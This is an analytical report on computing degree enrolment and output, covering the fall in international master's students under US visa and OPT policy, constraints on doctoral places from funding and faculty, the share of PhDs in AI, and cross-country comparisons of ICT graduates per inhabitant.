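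The figures for women fit the visa explanation. Among students in these programmes whose residency is known, about 66 percent of women are nonresident, compared with 54 percent of men, so a loss of international students should reduce women's enrolment more than men's. Women's enrolment in the fixed group fell 34 percent.

The dates fit less well, because the survey assigns total enrolment to 2024–25 and the Trump administration's main visa changes began in spring 2025. According to AAU, an association of research universities, international graduate enrolment was already falling by then, mostly at master's level, but only by about 3 percent in 2024–25. If the Taulbee totals do describe that year, visa policy can explain little of the drop, but it could explain a lot if some departments reported their autumn 2025 numbers instead.

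### From a visa rule to a missing graduate

An international student has to apply, receive an offer, accept it, get a visa and arrive before a university can count a new enrolment. Losses at these stages multiply, so several modest declines can produce a large one. If applications fall 10 percent, the share of admitted students who accept falls 10 percent, and the share of accepting students who get a visa in time falls 15 percent, arrivals fall about 31 percent (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69).

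Applications and offers both fell for autumn 2026, and fell more for master's programmes than for doctorates, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026). The prospect of work probably matters most at this stage, because an applicant who pays full tuition weighs it against future earnings. In a survey of international students already in the country by NAFSA, an association for international education, 54 percent said they would not have enrolled if OPT had been abolished, The PIE News reported. Allocating H-1B visas by wage level, which would favour experienced workers over new graduates, would have kept 53 percent away, by their own account. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents had already come, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many applicants either change would deter.

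For autumn 2025, international master's applicants accepted fewer offers, while doctoral acceptances held steady or rose, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions*. Graduate schools named visa barriers as the main reason students declined offers, although only 17 percent of the institutions surveyed responded.

The US government issued 35.6 percent fewer new student visas in summer 2025 than a year earlier, according to *New Student Visas Dropped 35.6% Last Summer* (2026) by NAICU, an association of private colleges. Over the whole of 2025, the fall was 23 percent, and 56.6 percent for Indian students, according to Inside Higher Ed figures cited in Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026). Visa numbers fall both when consulates refuse more people and when fewer people apply, so these figures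 combine the effect of the rules with a loss of interest. Some of the barriers are clear, however. A travel ban affects nationals of 39 countries, according to NAFSA's *Visa Bans, Visa Appointment Issues and Policy Uncertainty*, and 82.6 percent of institutions in the 2026 graduate schools' survey said their admitted students had waited longer for visas.

The number of new international students at all levels fell from 277,118 to 228,123 in 2025–26, according to data from the Institute of International Education's (IIE) Open Doors survey in *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data* (Nair, 2026). International master's enrolment fell 22 percent while doctoral enrolment rose 3 percent, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026). Both groups use the same consulates, so the difference suggests that cost and job prospects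 also deterred master's students. But a doctorate takes five years or more, so one small intake barely changes total doctoral enrolment.

The National Student Clearinghouse found a much smaller fall that autumn. Its count of international graduate students fell 6 percent, or nearly 10,000, after growing more than 50 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Foreign Enrollment at US Colleges Sinks, First Time in Years* (2026). The IIE reported a 13 percent fall for the same group, which combines master's and doctoral students.

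### Graduates at work hide the fall

Many headline totals for international students include people who have finished their degrees and are working on OPT. The number on OPT rose 14 percent to 335,785 in 2025–26, which is why the overall total fell only 2.7 percent. The effect is large for India, the largest source of students. Open Doors lists 116,609 Indian graduate students, 34 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 182,201 Indians on OPT, 27 percent more.

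IANS's *Indian students in US fall 13.5 pc to 317,000* (2026) reports that the number of Indians at master's level in US government visa records fell 20 percent between October 2025 and October 2026, from 292,929 to 234,034. These records also include graduates on OPT, so the figures are a poor measure of how many Indians are now studying for a master's.

Participation in OPT fell 6 percent in autumn 2026, its first decline in five years, according to *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026). One likely reason is that the government stopped processing applications from citizens of countries under the travel ban for several months. Smaller graduating classes will reduce the number further.

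The government has also proposed charging colleges at least $70,000 for each graduate who enters the programme. A university with 500 such graduates each year would owe at least $35 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security argues that reducing fraud outweighs any harm to colleges and employers (Alonso, 2026, *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*). Dozens of institutions replied that they could not afford the fee and that passing it on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system (Alonso, 2026, *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*).

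Nobody has paid this fee yet, so it cannot have reduced OPT numbers directly. The proposal may already be putting off applicants, but that is conjecture. In the IIE's autumn 2026 survey, 95 percent of institutions predicted that students would look elsewhere if the government limited OPT. The institutions may well be right, but they also have a financial reason to oppose the change.

Another rule would end "duration of status", which lets students stay as long as they keep their student status, and replace it with a fixed term of four years. It was due to start on September 15, according to Axios' *New visa rules loom as Virginia loses international students* (2026), but *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that a judge has temporarily blocked it. A two-year master's fits within the limit, but adding three years of OPT would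 exceed it, so a computing graduate would probably need government approval to use the full work period. Seventy-eight percent of graduate schools expect the rule to reduce applications, but it has not been in force long enough to test that expectation.

### Autumn 2026 and the new loan limits

Graduate enrolment in computer and information sciences fell 10.4 percent in autumn 2026, according to preliminary figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. Master's enrolment across all fields fell 3.7 percent. The computing figure includes doctoral students, and the preliminary data cover only about 46 percent of institutions.

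This was also the first academic year with new caps on federal loans to graduate students. International students generally cannot take these loans, so the caps can directly reduce only the intake of American students. Palmer and Knott (2026) report in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that Matthew Holsapple, a senior research director at the Clearinghouse, said the data do not show whether the caps or other policies are affecting enrolment.

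The effects are hard to separate, as a rough calculation shows. The IIE's autumn survey found 15 percent fewer international graduate students across all subjects. If international students made up 55 percent of graduate computing enrolment and their numbers fell by the same 15 percent, that fall would account for about 8 of the 10.4 points, and American enrolment would have fallen by about 5 percent. A 19 percent fall in international enrolment would explain the whole decline. Any effects of the loan caps and the weak market for junior programmers would be limited to the remainder, which is small and uncertain.

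Some universities are already short of tuition money. Cleveland State University in Ohio has 828 international students in all subjects, down 46 percent from 1,542, and fewer than 50 new ones arrived this autumn. Hollingsworth reports that the university's provost, Nigamanth Sridhar, estimates the cost at $2 million to $4 million. If a university responds by cutting courses or teachers, American students lose places too.

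Degree counts will take longer to fall. A student who started a two-year master's in autumn 2025 will normally graduate in spring 2027 and, at the current reporting delay, will first appear in the AI Index in 2029.

### Where the students went instead

US records can show that a student did not arrive, but not where the student went instead. In the IIE's autumn 2026 survey, 60 percent of institutions said that students choosing other countries had contributed to the decline, while 88 percent cited visa applications and 70 percent cited travel restrictions. These figures reflect the opinions of the universities that lost the students. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, says students are going to places like China, but she gives no count.

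Prospective students' interest in the United States fell by half between January and April 2025 on Studyportals, a company that runs websites for comparing degrees, according to The PIE News. Browsing takes little effort, so this drop exaggerates the likely loss of students. The country's position was weakening long before the new rules. It still attracted more international students than any other country in 2023, but its share had dropped since 2017, according to NSF's *U.S. Science, Technology, Engineering, Mathematics Talent*.

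None of this shows how many prospective computing students went to the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany or Australia, or stayed at home. A better test would compare new master's enrolment by nationality and subject in each of those countries before and after 2025. For example, a jump in the number of Indian computing students in Ireland would be good evidence of diversion if Ireland had not changed its visa or work rules at the same time. The comparison would still miss students who enrolled at home or took a job instead of doing a master's.

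## Doctorates: many applications, few places

A doctoral programme is harder to expand than a master's programme because each new student needs several years of funding and a professor willing to supervise.

### From application to thesis

In North America, students usually apply to a department in December for the following autumn, with transcripts, letters of recommendation and a statement of their research interests. Many apply straight from a bachelor's degree. A committee screens the applications, but in most computing departments a particular professor also has to want to take the student and expect to be able to support them. The offer normally covers tuition and includes a living stipend.

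Most funding for doctoral students comes from assistantships. A research assistant works on a project funded by a professor's grant and often turns that work into a thesis. A teaching assistant marks assignments and runs classes, and is paid from the department's teaching budget. Other students win fellowships, which usually give them more freedom to choose a topic. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), most doctoral students receive one of these kinds of support, but the median stipend is a third of the median starting salary for new computer science bachelor's graduates.

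Students spend about the first two years on courses and early research, then take a qualifying exam, which tests whether they are ready for independent work. Most departments later require them to defend a thesis proposal. The rest of the doctorate is research, usually published as conference papers, and it ends when a committee of professors accepts the thesis.

Estimates of how long a doctorate takes differ. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) allows two years from entry to the qualifying exam and five to the degree when it compares entering classes with later graduates. The National Academies put the median at seven years, which may include time that some students spent on an earlier master's degree. The departments in the table below had about 10,000 computer science doctoral students in 2025 and had been admitting around 1,600 a year, which suggests an average stay of a little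 over six years, including students who left without a degree.

### Record degrees and a smaller entering class

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, bases its trends on a fixed group of 63 departments and schools.

| Computer science, fixed group | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New doctoral students | about 1,230 | about 1,700 | 1,446 |
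| Total doctoral enrolment | 8,059 | about 9,600 | 10,056 |
| Doctorates awarded | 897 | 1,164 | 1,351 |

The number of doctorates awarded rose 51 percent in five years and 16 percent in the last year, while the number of new doctoral students fell 15 percent in 2025. As with bachelor's degrees, these figures describe different classes. Most 2025 graduates started between 2018 and 2020, and most students who started in autumn 2025 will graduate between 2030 and 2032. The survey shows the same pattern across all computing fields, where new students fell 12.8 percent and doctorates rose 14.4 percent.

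The association attributes the record to the large classes that entered between 2020 and 2022, but they can only be part of the explanation. The group admitted about 1,230 students in autumn 2020, fewer than the 1,351 who graduated in 2025, and its largest class, the 1,714 students who entered in 2021, had been studying for less than four years. Many of the graduates almost certainly started before 2020, and the pandemic may have delayed some of them.

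If so, the association's suggestion that output may already be at or near its peak is probably premature. The 2021 class reaches its fifth year in 2026 and its seventh in 2028. The 86 departments that supplied a forecast in 2025 also expect more graduates. They predict an average of 23.3 doctorates each for the following year, about 15 percent above the average for departments that reported awards in 2025. Siek and Batten point out that these forecasts tend to be too high. In 2024 departments predicted a rise of about 30 percent, and the actual rise was 14.4 percent among those that reported in both years. Halving the new forecast increase would still leave growth of 7 or 8 percent.

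Total enrolment is likely to start falling sooner. In the fixed group, 1,446 students entered and 1,351 graduated, a gain of only 95 before subtracting those who quit. In the broader comparison, enrolment has already fallen 2.2 percent. The national total was still growing a year earlier. NCSES's *Doctoral student enrollment, by detailed fields* lists 14,291 doctoral students in computer and information sciences in 2017 and 22,484 in 2023, and a later NCSES table lists 24,010 in 2024.

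The smaller class that entered in 2025 will reduce the number of doctorates gradually. Suppose that, of the students who complete, 30 percent finish in five years, 40 percent in six and 30 percent in seven. If the 15 percent fall in entrants lasts for only one class, the largest drop in doctorates would be 6 percent, in 2031. If every later class is just as small, the drop would grow from 4.5 percent in 2030 to 10.5 percent in 2031 and the full 15 percent in 2032.

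### Fifteen applications for every new student

| All computing fields, 2025 | Departments and schools | Total | Nonresident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 125 | 47,267 | 77.1% |
| Offers | 141 | 5,955 | 71.3% |
| New students | 141 | 3,140 | 68.7% |
| Total enrolment | 141 | 19,052 | 65.6% |
| Doctorates awarded | 109 | 2,198 | 63.5% |

These figures cover all respondents to the 2025 survey, and the last three shares exclude students whose residency is unknown. Departments made about one offer for every eight applications and enrolled about one student for every 15. The true odds per application are slightly worse, because 16 of the departments and schools that reported offers did not report applications. Per department, there were 378 applications, 42 offers and 22 new students.

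The ratio of 15 to one counts applications rather than people, so it may overstate the surplus of applicants. If each person sent five applications to these departments, there were about 9,500 applicants, or three for every student who enrolled. If each sent eight, there were about 5,900, or fewer than two per enrolled student, and if each sent 15, there was just one. Applicants also apply to universities outside the survey, and many are not strong enough for any department to want, so the number of qualified people turned away is unknown.

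The trend over time is better evidence that the number of places usually limits class size. In the fixed group, international applications rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419, a combined increase of 78 percent. Yet the 2025 entering class in computer science was 16 percent smaller than the one in 2021. If a shortage of applicants had been limiting classes, this increase should have made them larger. Some of the growth may come from the same people sending more applications, but they would have to send nearly twice as many each to account for all of it.

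The number of Americans earning doctorates may depend on how many apply, even if the total number of doctorates depends on the number of places. Departments made 1,710 offers from 10,817 domestic applications, a success rate of 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for international applications. If each domestic applicant sent eight applications, there were only about 1,350 applicants, fewer than the number of offers.

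This distinction matters to employers that need US citizens. The National Academies heard testimony that national laboratories, defence contractors and federal agencies struggle to hire people with computing doctorates because too few domestic students earn them. The proposed remedies include giving undergraduates research experience and helping them prepare applications. These measures could change who gets the places, but they would increase the total number of doctorates only if departments also had room for more students.

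International students have made up most of the graduates for well over a decade. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) puts their share of new computer science PhDs in North America at 45.8 percent in 2010 and 68.6 percent in 2021. In 2025 their share was 64 percent among graduates with known residency. The Computing Research Association's own summary gives the 2025 share as roughly half because it is calculated from all 1,909 computer science doctorates, including 410 whose recipients' residency is unknown.

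### Professors as a limit

Stanford HAI counted 6,683 computing faculty in the United States and Canada in 2024–25, using Taulbee data. Of these, 4,220 were tenure-track faculty, who do most of the doctoral supervision. The rest were teaching professors, other instructors, research staff and postdoctoral researchers. The 2023 edition reported 8,149 faculty in 2021, but the survey's methods have changed, and Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two totals. The newest figure, 7,478 in the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, covers yet another set of departments.

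In 2025 the median department awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor, or roughly one per professor every two years and three months. At that rate, producing another 500 doctorates a year would take about 1,100 more professors, an increase of a quarter over the number in the departments counted in 2024–25.

At the 2025 pace, hiring 1,100 professors from outside the existing faculty would take more than five years, even if nobody retired. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships that year and filled 303. About a third of the new assistant professors whose origin is known came from another university, which helps one department at another's expense. That leaves about 200 new assistant professors a year from outside the existing faculty. Once hired, a professor needs about six more years to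 see a first student through to the degree.

Departments do not seem to be short of suitable candidates. When a post stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down the offer (46 percent of cases). Departments said they had found no one who met their goals in only 21 percent of cases.

Faculty numbers are also falling for now. In a fixed group of 89 departments and schools, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6 percent in 2025, associate professors 1.1 percent and full professors 5.4 percent. It was the first year since at least 2020 in which all three ranks shrank. Departments still plan to have 11.5 percent more assistant professors next year, though not all of their searches will succeed.

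Even so, the number of professors does not determine the number of doctorates. Between 2012 and 2021, tenure-track faculty in North American computing grew 17 percent, from 4,536 to 5,310, while the number of new computer science PhDs fell from 1,929 to 1,893. Since 2020, however, tenure-track faculty in the fixed group have grown only about 12 percent, while doctorates in the separate group of 63 have grown 51 percent. Professors can evidently supervise more students than they did a decade ago, at least when they have the money to fund them.

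### Grants and other money

The federal government supplied about three-quarters of the outside research money in US computer science departments in 2021, according to the 2023 AI Index. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supplied 34.9 percent of the total, military research offices 20.3 percent, industry 12.1 percent, the defence research agency DARPA 8.8 percent and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) 6.8 percent.

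Median research spending from external sources rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025 in 57 US departments and schools that the Computing Research Association follows. That is an increase of 50.6 percent, or about a fifth after inflation, as prices rose by roughly a quarter over those years.

The growth is very uneven. Between 2024 and 2025, spending at the 90th percentile of departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed in the poorest quarter. A few rich departments may be able to support many more students, but spending at most did not grow nearly as much.

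A professor admitting doctoral students has to plan funding several years ahead. Suppose a grant pays for two students for three years, but each will probably need six years of support. If the professor is not confident of winning a second grant, it is safer to admit only one student. Doubt about future funding can therefore reduce admissions before any cut appears in spending figures.

Such doubt was well founded in 2025. *NIH's Role in Sustaining the U.S. Economy* (2026), a report from United for Medical Research, which campaigns for NIH funding, describes long delays in grant reviews and awards. By mid-June, NIH awards were about 30 percent below their level in earlier years. The agency still spent its full budget by the September deadline, largely by paying for multi-year grants in advance, so it funded substantially fewer awards.

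An agency with $5 million for new grants, each worth $1 million over five years, can start 25 if it pays $200,000 a year for each, but only five if it pays the full amount at the start. The shortage of new grants eases later, because the agency owes nothing more on those it has already paid for, but until then fewer professors have a new grant that can support a student. The direct effect on computing is probably small, because little of its money comes from the NIH. The same change at the NSF would affect about five times as much of the field's outside funding.

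Falling enrolment also puts pressure on the teaching money that supports doctoral students. Departments with fewer undergraduates need fewer teaching assistants, and the Computing Research Association expects the collapse in master's enrolment to affect department revenue immediately. A university that used master's tuition to support doctoral students will have less to spend on them.

### Why the 2025 class was smaller

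Visa problems do not seem to have been the main cause. If they had kept many international students away, the nonresident share of new doctoral students should have fallen. Among those with known residency, it barely changed, from 69.2 percent in autumn 2024 to 68.7 percent in autumn 2025. The two surveys cover different departments, so a modest visa effect could still be hidden, but the number of American entrants seems to have fallen by about the same proportion as the number of international entrants.

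The loss of faculty could explain about a third of the 15 percent fall. The fixed group had about 5 percent fewer tenure-track professors than a year earlier, which would have reduced the number of new students by about 5 percent if each professor took on as many as before. Worries about grants and teaching budgets may plausibly explain much of the rest, though the survey does not measure them.

It is not clear that departments made fewer offers. US computer science departments reported 5,847 offers and 3,672 new students for autumn 2024, or 63 new students for every 100 offers. In 2025 the figure for all respondents was 53. If the two figures are comparable, a larger share of admitted students turned departments down, which a shortage of places cannot explain. The comparison may be misleading, because the 2025 figure includes Canadian departments and information schools, and the Council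 of Graduate Schools found that international applicants' acceptance of doctoral offers across all subjects held steady or rose that autumn.

### How many doctorates are in AI

| Degree year | AI share of new PhDs | Which PhDs the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.2% | Computer science |
| 2020 | 14.9% | Computer science |
| 2021 | 19.1% | Computer science |
| 2022–23 | 28% | All computing, known specialty |
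| 2023–24 | 30.2% | All computing, known specialty |
| 2023–24 | 23.2% | All computing, including unknown specialty |

The first three figures are from the 2023 AI Index. For 2022–23, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) reports more than a quarter, and Inside Higher Ed puts it at 28 percent. The last two come from Siek and Batten, who list 545 of 2,352 doctorates as being in AI and machine learning. The number of doctorates with an unknown specialty is also 545, so the share depends heavily on whether the denominator includes them.

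The increase since 2021 is therefore between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on how many of the earlier graduates had an unknown specialty. On either basis, AI is far ahead of every other specialty. The next largest in 2023–24, human-computer interaction, had 119 doctorates. The survey counts robotics and computer vision separately from AI, with 107 doctorates, although much of that work relies on machine learning. AI remained the largest specialty in 2025.

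Between 2012 and 2021, AI's share of computer science PhDs rose from about 10.5 percent to 19.1 percent, but the total number of PhDs did not grow. Those shares imply that AI doctorates rose from roughly 200 to 360 a year, while doctorates in all other specialties combined fell from about 1,730 to 1,530. Existing professors and departments can thus train more AI researchers by changing what their students work on. The total has also grown since 2021.

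Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 362 to 442. These figures include only graduates known to have taken jobs in industry, academia or government in the United States or Canada. They exclude 103 of the 545 AI doctorates in 2024, including people who moved abroad and those whose employment is unknown. The 22 percent may also understate the growth, because the number of departments and schools answering the survey fell from 182 to 157 over the same period.

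Federal statistics show far fewer AI doctorates. An NCSES table has 2,595 US doctorates in computer and information sciences, of which 295, or 11 percent, are in AI. The table lists each doctorate under a single field, and 1,772 are under computer science. Many of those graduates probably wrote their theses on machine learning, so the Taulbee specialty figures are the better guide to how many new PhDs have been trained in AI research.

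### Doctorates in Europe and China

In much of Europe, a doctorate follows a separate master's degree and officially lasts three or four years, so the total time after a bachelor's degree is similar to that in the United States. Universities in Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia employ many doctoral candidates on fixed-term contracts. A place there also often depends on whether a professor has money for it.

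Between 2022 and 2023, the number of doctorates in information and communication technologies rose 13 percent in France, 5 percent in the United Kingdom and 4 percent in the United States, and hardly changed in Germany, according to OECD data used by Stanford HAI. One year of data is weak evidence of a trend, because a few dozen doctoral graduates can change a national figure by several percent.

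China has been expanding for longer. Using data from 2011 to 2020, the National Academies report that China is outpacing the United States, especially in computing and related fields, although the Chinese figures count computer science under engineering.

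## Which countries produce the most graduates, in total and per inhabitant

The United States produces more graduates in information and communication technologies (ICT) at every degree level than any other country with comparable data, but it also has far more people than most of those countries. Per inhabitant, it ranks sixth among the 15 largest producers of bachelor's graduates, fourth for master's degrees and ninth for doctorates. The comparison does not include China and India, which both probably produce more bachelor's graduates than the United States.

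### Totals in 2023

The OECD counts in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition cover the 15 countries that produced the most graduates at each level in 2023. The OECD's newest yearly survey, *Education at a Glance 2026*, came out in September 2026, so figures for 2024 may soon change the order of countries with similar counts.

| Rank | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 122,814 | United States, 86,301 | United States, 2,874 |
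| 2 | Brazil, 80,316 | United Kingdom, 27,624 | United Kingdom, 1,218 |
| 3 | Mexico, 33,861 | France, 15,233 | Germany, 1,004 |
| 4 | Germany, 21,504 | Germany, 12,650 | France, 830 |
| 5 | United Kingdom, 20,703 | Australia, 8,895 | South Korea, 585 |

The American lead is largest for master's degrees, where the other 14 countries together had 98,360 graduates, only slightly more than the United States alone. Much of that lead was new, as the US total rose by about 30,600 in 2023 from 55,706 the year before, an increase larger than the United Kingdom's entire output. The lead will probably shrink again, because most of these graduates came from abroad and US master's enrolment in computing has since fallen sharply. The British total grew 27 percent in 2023, while Australia's fell 8 percent and Canada's 17 percent.

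Brazil, which ranks second at bachelor's level, increased its total by 30 percent in 2023. If both countries repeated their 2023 increases every year, Brazil would pass the United States by 2027, but one year of growth is a weak basis for a forecast. The two totals also may not be comparable, because Brazil's bachelor's category is probably wider than the American one. Brazilian universities award technologist degrees in computing that take only two to three years. The OECD series has no women's share for Brazil at the two-year, or short-cycle, level, which suggests that Brazil records few or no ICT graduates there and counts its technologists as bachelor's graduates. Adding the 39,213 US short-cycle degrees to the US bachelor's total would give 162,027, about twice Brazil's figure.

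Some other countries produce more computing graduates below bachelor's level than at bachelor's level. Spain had 20,932 short-cycle ICT graduates in 2023 and 7,118 bachelor's graduates. Turkey had 20,884 and 7,774, and Canada had 15,885 and 13,590. A ranking based on bachelor's degrees therefore understates how many technicians and programmers these three countries train.

The number of bachelor's graduates is a poor guide to how many researchers a country trains. Brazil had 65 percent as many bachelor's graduates as the United States but 15 percent as many doctorates. Germany had 18 percent as many bachelor's graduates as the United States but 35 percent as many doctorates.

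### The same graduates per inhabitant

Dividing the OECD counts by rounded official population estimates for 2023 gives a different order. A dash means the country is not among the 15 largest producers at that level.

| Country | Population (millions) | Bachelor's per 100,000 people | Master's per 100,000 people | Doctorates per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 26.7 | 54 | 33 | 18 |
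| Peru | 33.8 | 45 | – | – |
| Poland | 37.7 | 39 | 12 | – |
| Brazil | 211 | 38 | – | 2 |
| South Korea | 51.7 | 38 | 6 | 11 |
| United States | 335 | 37 | 26 | 9 |
| Canada | 40.1 | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 68.3 | 30 | 40 | 18 |
| Mexico | 130 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Germany | 83.3 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| France | 68.2 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| Ireland | 5.3 | – | 74 | – |
| Finland | 5.6 | – | – | 27 |
| Switzerland | 8.9 | – | – | 21 |

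Australia produces more graduates per inhabitant than the United States at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels. Ireland, with 3,906 master's graduates, has nearly three times the US rate at that level, and Finland, with 152 doctorates, has about three times the US doctoral rate. Mexico ranks third in the world table for bachelor's degrees but has one of the lowest doctoral rates on the list.

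The bachelor's-level rates of Brazil, South Korea and the United States are too close to rank. Brazil's 2022 census counted about 203 million people, fewer than later official estimates, and using that number would raise its rate from 38 to 40. Including short-cycle degrees would raise the rate to 48 in the United States, from 15 to 58 in Spain and from 34 to about 73 in Canada. However, it would count some people twice, because they earn a two-year degree and later a bachelor's.

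The list also leaves out small countries with high rates. Finland is missing from the bachelor's column only because its total is too small for the top 15. According to European data, it had 53 informatics graduates per 100,000 people in 2022, about the same rate as Australia.

Small countries tend to occupy both ends of a ranking like this, while a large country averages over its strong and weak regions. Massachusetts alone would probably look very different from the United States as a whole. Pooling European countries therefore allows a fairer comparison with the United States. The seven European Union members among the 15 largest producers of doctorates have about 293 million inhabitants and awarded 2,815 ICT doctorates, or 9.6 per million people, against 8.6 in the United States. This overstates the EU rate a little, because it leaves out the members that produce few doctorates. For master's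 degrees, the eight EU members on the list have about 339 million people, almost the same as the United States, but produced only 47,470 graduates, or 14 per 100,000 people, just over half the American rate.

Per inhabitant, the United States produces about as many doctoral graduates as Europe and far more master's graduates. This difference is consistent with how the two degrees work in the United States, where tuition pays for most master's places, while grants and professors' time limit the number of doctorates.

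### Informatics graduates in Europe

The narrower informatics data allow a closer comparison within Europe. Informatics Europe's *Bachelor-Level Informatics Education in Europe* (2025) uses official national statistics that experts have checked. The association also has to decide which degrees to count as informatics, because the subject's name differs between languages. According to Informatics Europe's *Data Portal*, the aim is to provide statistics that match what the academic community recognises as informatics.

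Stanford HAI's 2024 edition used these data to rank countries by graduates per 100,000 inhabitants in 2022.

| Rank | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finland, 53.4 | Ireland, 31.2 | Finland, 2.05 |
| 2 | Norway, 42.6 | United Kingdom, 29.8 | Estonia, 1.90 |
| 3 | Netherlands, 38.6 | Estonia, 27.4 | United Kingdom, 1.58 |
| 4 | Ireland, 38.4 | Finland, 26.2 | Czech Republic, 1.39 |
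| 5 | United Kingdom, 37.4 | Czech Republic, 14.7 | Switzerland, 1.32 |

The United Kingdom is the only large country near the top in graduates per inhabitant at every level. It also had the most graduates in total, with 25,040 bachelor's, 19,965 master's and 1,060 doctoral. Germany came second in all three totals, with 19,920, 11,092 and 910, but its rates per inhabitant were ordinary. The top four countries had much higher master's rates than the rest, and Finland, in fourth place, had nearly twice the rate of the Czech Republic, in fifth.

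Finland's lead in doctorates has shrunk. The number it awards each year fell 18 percent between 2012 and 2022, while the number rose 18 percent in Britain and 86 percent in Estonia and barely changed in Germany. Over the same decade, the number of bachelor's degrees more than doubled in Norway, Turkey and Switzerland but fell 21 percent in the Czech Republic, 15 percent in Poland and 14 percent in Spain. Master's degrees grew fastest in Germany, by 259 percent, although some of that growth probably came from universities replacing the old *Diplom*, a single long degree, with separate bachelor's and master's degrees.

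For some countries the Informatics Europe counts are nowhere near the OECD's for the same year.

| Graduates in 2022 | OECD, ICT | Informatics Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, master's | 3,728 | 1,620 |
| United Kingdom, master's | 21,688 | 19,965 |
| Turkey, bachelor's | 6,023 | 13,826 |
| Italy, doctorates | 194 | 581 |
| Spain, doctorates | 247 | 479 |
| Finland, doctorates | 140 | 114 |

Computer engineering probably explains much of the difference for Turkey, Italy and Spain. Informatics Europe includes it, while national statisticians may report it to the OECD under engineering. This cannot explain the difference for Ireland, where the OECD counts more than twice as many graduates as Informatics Europe. The OECD's Irish figure may include conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, or programmes that Informatics Europe's experts did not regard as informatics, but neither source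 confirms this.

Ireland's lead in master's graduates depends heavily on the source. In 2022, Ireland had about 72 per 100,000 people and the United Kingdom had 32, according to the OECD counts. In the Informatics Europe counts, the two were almost equal, and the United Kingdom would have ranked first if Ireland had produced about 75 fewer graduates. Finland's lead in doctorates is more certain because it ranks first in both sources. Stanford HAI also warns against comparing the European rates with figures from the Taulbee Survey, which is narrower.

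*Informatics Europe Higher Education Data Portal updated* (Chui, 2026) reports that the portal now extends to the 2023/24 academic year and covers 25 countries, including Iceland for the first time. A current ranking should start with these newer European data.

Some national statistical offices have published more recent figures. The Czech Statistical Office's *Students of ICT fields* (2026) reports 4,740 ICT graduates in 2025, of whom 2,918 completed bachelor's programmes. That is about 27 bachelor's graduates per 100,000 people, compared with 24.7 in the Informatics Europe data for 2022. The two sources use different definitions, but the long Czech decline seems at least to have stopped.

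Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes newer figures for STEM subjects as a whole, but they are a poor substitute for computing figures. In 2024, 36.4 percent of Irish students and 35.8 percent of Finnish students were in STEM, the two highest shares in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Ireland leads EU's STEM surge, but Italy and Malta face striking declines* (2026). Both countries also do well in informatics. But the Netherlands, which ranked third in Europe for informatics bachelor's graduates per inhabitant in 2022, had one of the lowest STEM shares, at 18.8 percent.

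### China and India

The world table's largest gap is that it lacks China and India, the two most populous countries. Japan is effectively missing too, because the OECD series has no data on its ICT graduates by sex at any level, and Japan appears in none of the four lists of leading producers.

China and India, with a little over 1.4 billion people each, probably both produce more computing bachelor's graduates than the United States. To match the US total of 122,814, either would need only about 9 graduates per 100,000 inhabitants, which is roughly Turkey's rate, the lowest of the 15 countries on the OECD list. At Brazil's rate, each would produce more than 500,000 a year. It would be very surprising if China, or India with its large software industry, had a lower rate than all 15 countries. The United States is therefore probably third in the world for bachelor's degrees in computing,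 and it ranks first in the OECD table mainly because of which countries report data.

China and India would each need about 520,000 bachelor's graduates in ICT to match the American rate per inhabitant. Neither country has official statistics that clearly show whether it reaches that number.

China publishes graduate totals only for broad fields and counts computer science under engineering, so its engineering total includes civil, mechanical and chemical engineers. The total may also combine bachelor's degrees from four-year universities with three-year diplomas from vocational colleges, which are closer to short-cycle degrees. Adding it to the OECD table would compare Chinese graduates from all branches of engineering with American computer science graduates.

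China awards 1.5 to 2 science and engineering doctorates for every one awarded in the United States, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. If computing's share of these were the same in both countries, China would produce roughly 4,300 to 5,700 ICT doctorates a year, against 2,874 in the United States. That would clearly put China first in total, but it would have only 3 or 4 per million people, compared with 9 in the United States and 27 in Finland. Equal shares are a large assumption, however. If computing's share in China were half the US share, China would produce about 2,200 to 2,900, and the two countries could be level.

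India's government does collect data by subject, through the All India Survey on Higher Education, but the survey splits computing graduates between two headings. Computer engineering, usually a four-year Bachelor of Technology, is under engineering and technology, while the three-year Bachelor of Computer Applications and most science degrees in computing are under "IT and computer". Counting only one heading misses a large part of the field, and using the whole engineering total has the same fault as China's figure.

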